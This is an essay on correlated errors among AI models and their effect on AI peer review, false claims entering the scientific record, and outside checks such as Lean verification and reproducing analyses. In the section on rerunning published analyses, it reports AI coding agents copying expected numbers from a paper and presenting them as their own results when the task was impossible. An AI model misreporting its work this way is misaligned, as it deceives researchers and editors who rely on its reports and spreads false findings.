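*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It uses two public leaderboards that record models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

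Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both get wrong.

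Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because question writers include tempting wrong options that human test-takers would also pick. But AI authors and reviewers will meet tempting mistakes in research too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement in law. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

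Correlated errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and marked other models against it. The judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. An AI reviewer might therefore be least reliable when it judges the work of a more knowledgeable author.

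### What a panel of reviewers is worth

The formula from the previous section for the variance of an average also tells us how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. For n equally accurate reviewers whose errors correlate at ρ, it gives σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, and for m independent ones σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Five AI reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. A hundred are worth 1.66, and no number of them can exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67. Adding one equally accurate human reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes would raise the value of the five-reviewer panel by 1, provided the editor weights the scores sensibly, while adding 95 more AI reviewers would raise it by about 0.2.

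In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. The panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best member scored higher than the panel.

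More elaborate ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of the answers counted as errors are probably defensible, since people disagree about what a sentence implies. Spotting a flaw in a proof is a different task, and the correlation could be higher or lower there.

### Reviewers from different companies

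Choosing an AI reviewer from a different company than the AI author may do little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent when the researchers read the verdicts another way.

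The formula for two reviewers helps to explain why. If each accepts 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's error rate to 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent. A reviewer's accuracy should therefore matter more to an editor than which company made it.

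Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about both a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. The check misses errors that the models make consistently, by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Depending on the models and data, it could reveal 5 to 78 percent of the shared errors, and it is cheap enough for a journal to use.

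### How a false claim becomes accepted fact

False claims could become accepted as fact long before AI wrote or reviewed papers. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen et al., 2016) models a community that repeatedly tests one claim. Journals publish all positive results, which support the claim, but only some negative ones. Readers update their belief after each published result as if no results were missing. Testing stops when belief is high enough for the community to treat the claim as a fact, or low enough to reject it.

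Suppose a test comes out positive for 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80/5 = 16, and a negative result divides them by 95/20 = 4.75. So it takes nearly 1.8 negative results to cancel one positive result.

If the claim is false, 100 tests will produce about 5 positive and 95 negative results. If journals publish a tenth of the negative results, readers see 5 positive and 9.5 negative ones, just enough to make them doubt the claim. If journals publish a twentieth, readers see 5 positive and 4.75 negative ones. Readers who started at even odds would then put the odds that the claim is true at about 640 to 1. They would come to favour the false claim if journals published less than about 9 percent of the negative results.

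If the share of negative results that journals publish is below the tipping point, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because each new publication moves readers away from the truth on average. Flexible analysis also raises the tipping point. If researchers try several analyses and report the best one, the real rate of false positives might be 25 percent while readers still assume 5 percent. Journals would then have to publish about 59 percent of negative results to keep readers from being misled on average.

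Real publication rates for negative results can be close to the level at which false claims often become accepted as fact. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but published only 3 of the 24 negative ones as negative. They published another 5 with a positive spin.

Journals may be keener to publish negative results as a claim gains acceptance, because those results become more surprising. When Nissen and colleagues let the publication rate of negative results rise with belief in the claim, far fewer false claims in their model became accepted as facts. They point to a theory in evolutionary biology that symmetrical animals mate more successfully. The first papers all supported it, and negative results appeared in growing numbers once it was well known.

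### Where AI enters the model

Nissen and colleagues wrote before language models existed, and AI could change several of the quantities in their analysis. It could raise the share of negative results that reach the record by reducing the time a scientist needs to write up a failed experiment. It could also lower that share. The AI reviewers that Li and colleagues tested gave lower scores to papers about the failures of AI models, and they may treat failed experiments in other fields the same way.

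The rate of false positives could also rise or fall. It would rise if authors let an agent try dozens of statistical models and reported only the one that gave a positive result, and fall if they used AI to find coding mistakes before publishing.

Shared errors violate the model's assumption that each test errs independently. Two independent positive results multiply the odds by 16 × 16 = 256. If both teams relied on the same AI agent and it made the same mistake twice, the second result adds nothing and the correct factor is 16. Readers who count papers would overrate the evidence even if journals published every negative result.

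Shared errors could also keep surprising negative results from correcting false claims. That correction relies on reviewers who find such results interesting, but an AI reviewer trained on a literature that treats a claim as fact might instead take the surprise as a sign that the experiment went wrong. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by giving AI reviewers pairs of papers with identical methods, one supporting an accepted claim and one contradicting it.

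### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the strongest outside check. In the programming language Lean, a human or AI author writes out every step of a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel has no training data, and its result doesn't depend on the quality of the prose or the author's fame.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any referee to read. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*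 (2026) that they certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, so nobody had to trust Claude's or another model's opinion of it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because this is the one step where a shared error could enter. If one AI translates a conjecture into Lean and another approves the translation, both might overlook that the Lean version is easier to prove than the original. Many mathematicians will examine the few lines that state a famous conjecture, but an obscure result in an AI-written paper may not get that attention.

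Lean also can't check whether a claim about the world is true. It could confirm that a conclusion follows from a table of patients' results, but not that the results are real.

### Rerunning published analyses

In empirical research, the easiest outside check is to run a paper's code on its data and see whether it produces the published numbers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how well people and AI do this. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper and look for coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some were led by AI. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT did the work, and the people weren't allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

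| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning those that could affect a paper's claims. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Perhaps people who have an assistant read the code less closely.

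The 37 percent figure is out of date because the teams worked with GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues already call it a lower bound. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results of 54 papers themselves, then tested newer agents on the same papers without human help. Claude Code got every tested result right for 78 percent of the papers, and Codex did so for 36 percent. Much of this gap came from practical obstacles, such as missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original researchers' computers.

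Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Both agents always did this when they had only the available data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63 percent and Codex's to 90 percent. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper and present it as their own result. Ten tasks is a small sample, but it shows lock-in on a small scale, because the agents used the paper as evidence for its own claim.

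A journal can prevent this by hiding the published results from the agent and having an ordinary program compare them with the agent's numbers. A good agent does nearly as well without the paper. Claude Code solved 93.4 percent of all tasks without it and 94.5 percent with it.

Using agents to reproduce studies could save a lot of money. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce one study from a leading economics journal. If an agent handled 78 percent of papers and people handled the rest, the human cost would drop to about $80 per paper. It would be higher for real submissions, because their data and code are often incomplete, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues chose papers with working materials.

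Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistake in it. A tougher test is to give an agent the paper's text and data but not the code, and have it write its own. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tried this with 48 papers in economics and political science. For a large share of the findings, the agents' results at least matched the original on whether an effect was positive or negative. New code could expose a mistake in the original, although an AI agent might repeat the mistake if an AI also wrote the first version.

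None of these tests can detect invented data, because it will give the same result every time. To detect it, someone has to repeat the experiment and collect new data. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported that AI has so far sped up this step less than it has sped up writing.

### When AI corrects people

AI can also check human work, because it doesn't share all of people's blind spots. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published machine-learning papers. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second tried to filter out false alarms. The checker found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.

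The researchers who ran the study examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. Because it was their own study and they knew what the checker had reported, they may have been more inclined to agree. Still, all of the papers had passed peer review, so AI can find errors that human reviewers miss. The checker also suggested correct fixes for about three quarters of the mistakes, and it caught 60 percent of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in their own papers.

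The average number of mistakes GPT-5 found in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. AI writing might have contributed, but Bianchi and colleagues didn't separate AI-assisted papers from the rest. GPT-5 may also miss the mistakes that language models tend to make, in which case the real rise would be larger than the measured one.

AI has also corrected experts in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, each typically about a day's work for a world expert. The answers are numerical so that no language model is needed to grade them. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the experts' solutions.

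Human answer keys are wrong surprisingly often. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that models had apparently failed in widely used tests. In the three tests drawn from public exercises, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were real mistakes by the model. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference solutions or faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent expression √6P/18.

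Because these audits mostly covered questions that a model had failed on every attempt, they couldn't find shared errors in which the model and the answer key were wrong in the same way. They also suggest that Kim and colleagues may have overestimated shared errors, since several models that give the same "wrong" answer may all be right. When models agree with each other but not with a human source, it makes sense to check the answer independently by redoing the calculation or running the experiment.

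### How much checking is enough

An outside check can greatly reduce errors in the record even if it misses many of them. In the worked example from the first section, heavy copying and weak review left about 13 percent of claims false. Adding a check that catches 30 percent of the false claims that reviewers let through lowers q, the share of false claims that pass, from 0.95 to 0.665. The false share of the record then settles near 3.3 percent. The drop is this large because the false claims that the check removes can no longer be copied.

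Thoroughly checking even one claim in ten, chosen at random, would lower the false share to about 7.4 percent, provided the check is reliable and doesn't miss the same errors as the reviewers. A second AI review that caught only errors the first had already caught would leave q at 0.95.

### What journals and archives can do

Institutions have several ways to interrupt the loop:

| Remedy | Link it cuts | Main cost |
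|---|---|---|
| Checking references before review | From invented references to the record | Authors must explain false alarms |
| Banning authors who submit unchecked AI output | From careless authors to the record | Harsh on a careful author who misses one error |
| Requiring authors to disclose AI use | None directly, but labels help later users filter | Honest authors may attract suspicion |
| Recording which papers each AI system used | From a retracted paper to later answers and models | Storage, and loss of confidentiality |
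| Keeping dated human-written papers and reviews | From AI text to the next model's training | Old text contains no new findings |

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that adopting a safeguard doesn't prove that it works, and that safeguards often shift burdens to someone else. Paper-mill detectors, for instance, save editors time but leave honest authors to deal with false alarms.

Reference checks are the easiest to assess. Without systematic checks, most invented references got past both arXiv's moderators and journals. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, software failed to match about 1.5 percent of references after cleaning, though most of these were probably real. About 0.4 percent of arXiv references were invented by August 2025. From this audit, we can estimate that a journal with similar software would query about one reference in a typical list of 50, and that about four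 in five queries would concern real works. An author can answer such a query in minutes. But the check doesn't detect real papers cited for claims they don't support.

The threat of a one-year ban from arXiv might make authors check their references, but only if they think they will get caught. The audit by Zhao and colleagues ends too early to show an effect. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating the audit and seeing whether invented references fell more on arXiv than on bioRxiv, provided bioRxiv hadn't introduced a similar penalty at the same time. If they fell about equally on both, better models would be the more likely cause.

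Disclosure rules depend even more on honesty. At ICML, hundreds of reviewers broke their promise not to use AI, and they were caught only because of hidden watermarks. A rule that nobody checks is likely to be broken more often. Disclosure also doesn't tell readers whether a claim is true, since a careful author may use AI and a careless one may not.

Records of which papers each system used would make it possible to deal with the effects of an error, though they would not prevent it. If a journal retracted a paper, the operator of a literature tool could find the answers that had cited it and warn the people who received them. A developer could see which models had been trained on it, although removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. The records would also let researchers trace a closed loop for the first time. But they would reveal what scientists ask and what developers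 train on, which both groups may want to keep private.

Dated archives have the best experimental support. Keeping old data limits the damage from training on model output, as does effective filtering of new text. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, a round of training on official conference reviews restored most of the variety that a reviewer model had lost. But old archives preserve old mistakes, such as the beta-amyloid theory of muscle disease, and a model can't learn from reviews written before ChatGPT how to judge methods invented since. To stay useful, an archive needs new reviews by people who work without AI, so conferences would have to keep recruiting such reviewers and checking that they don't use it.
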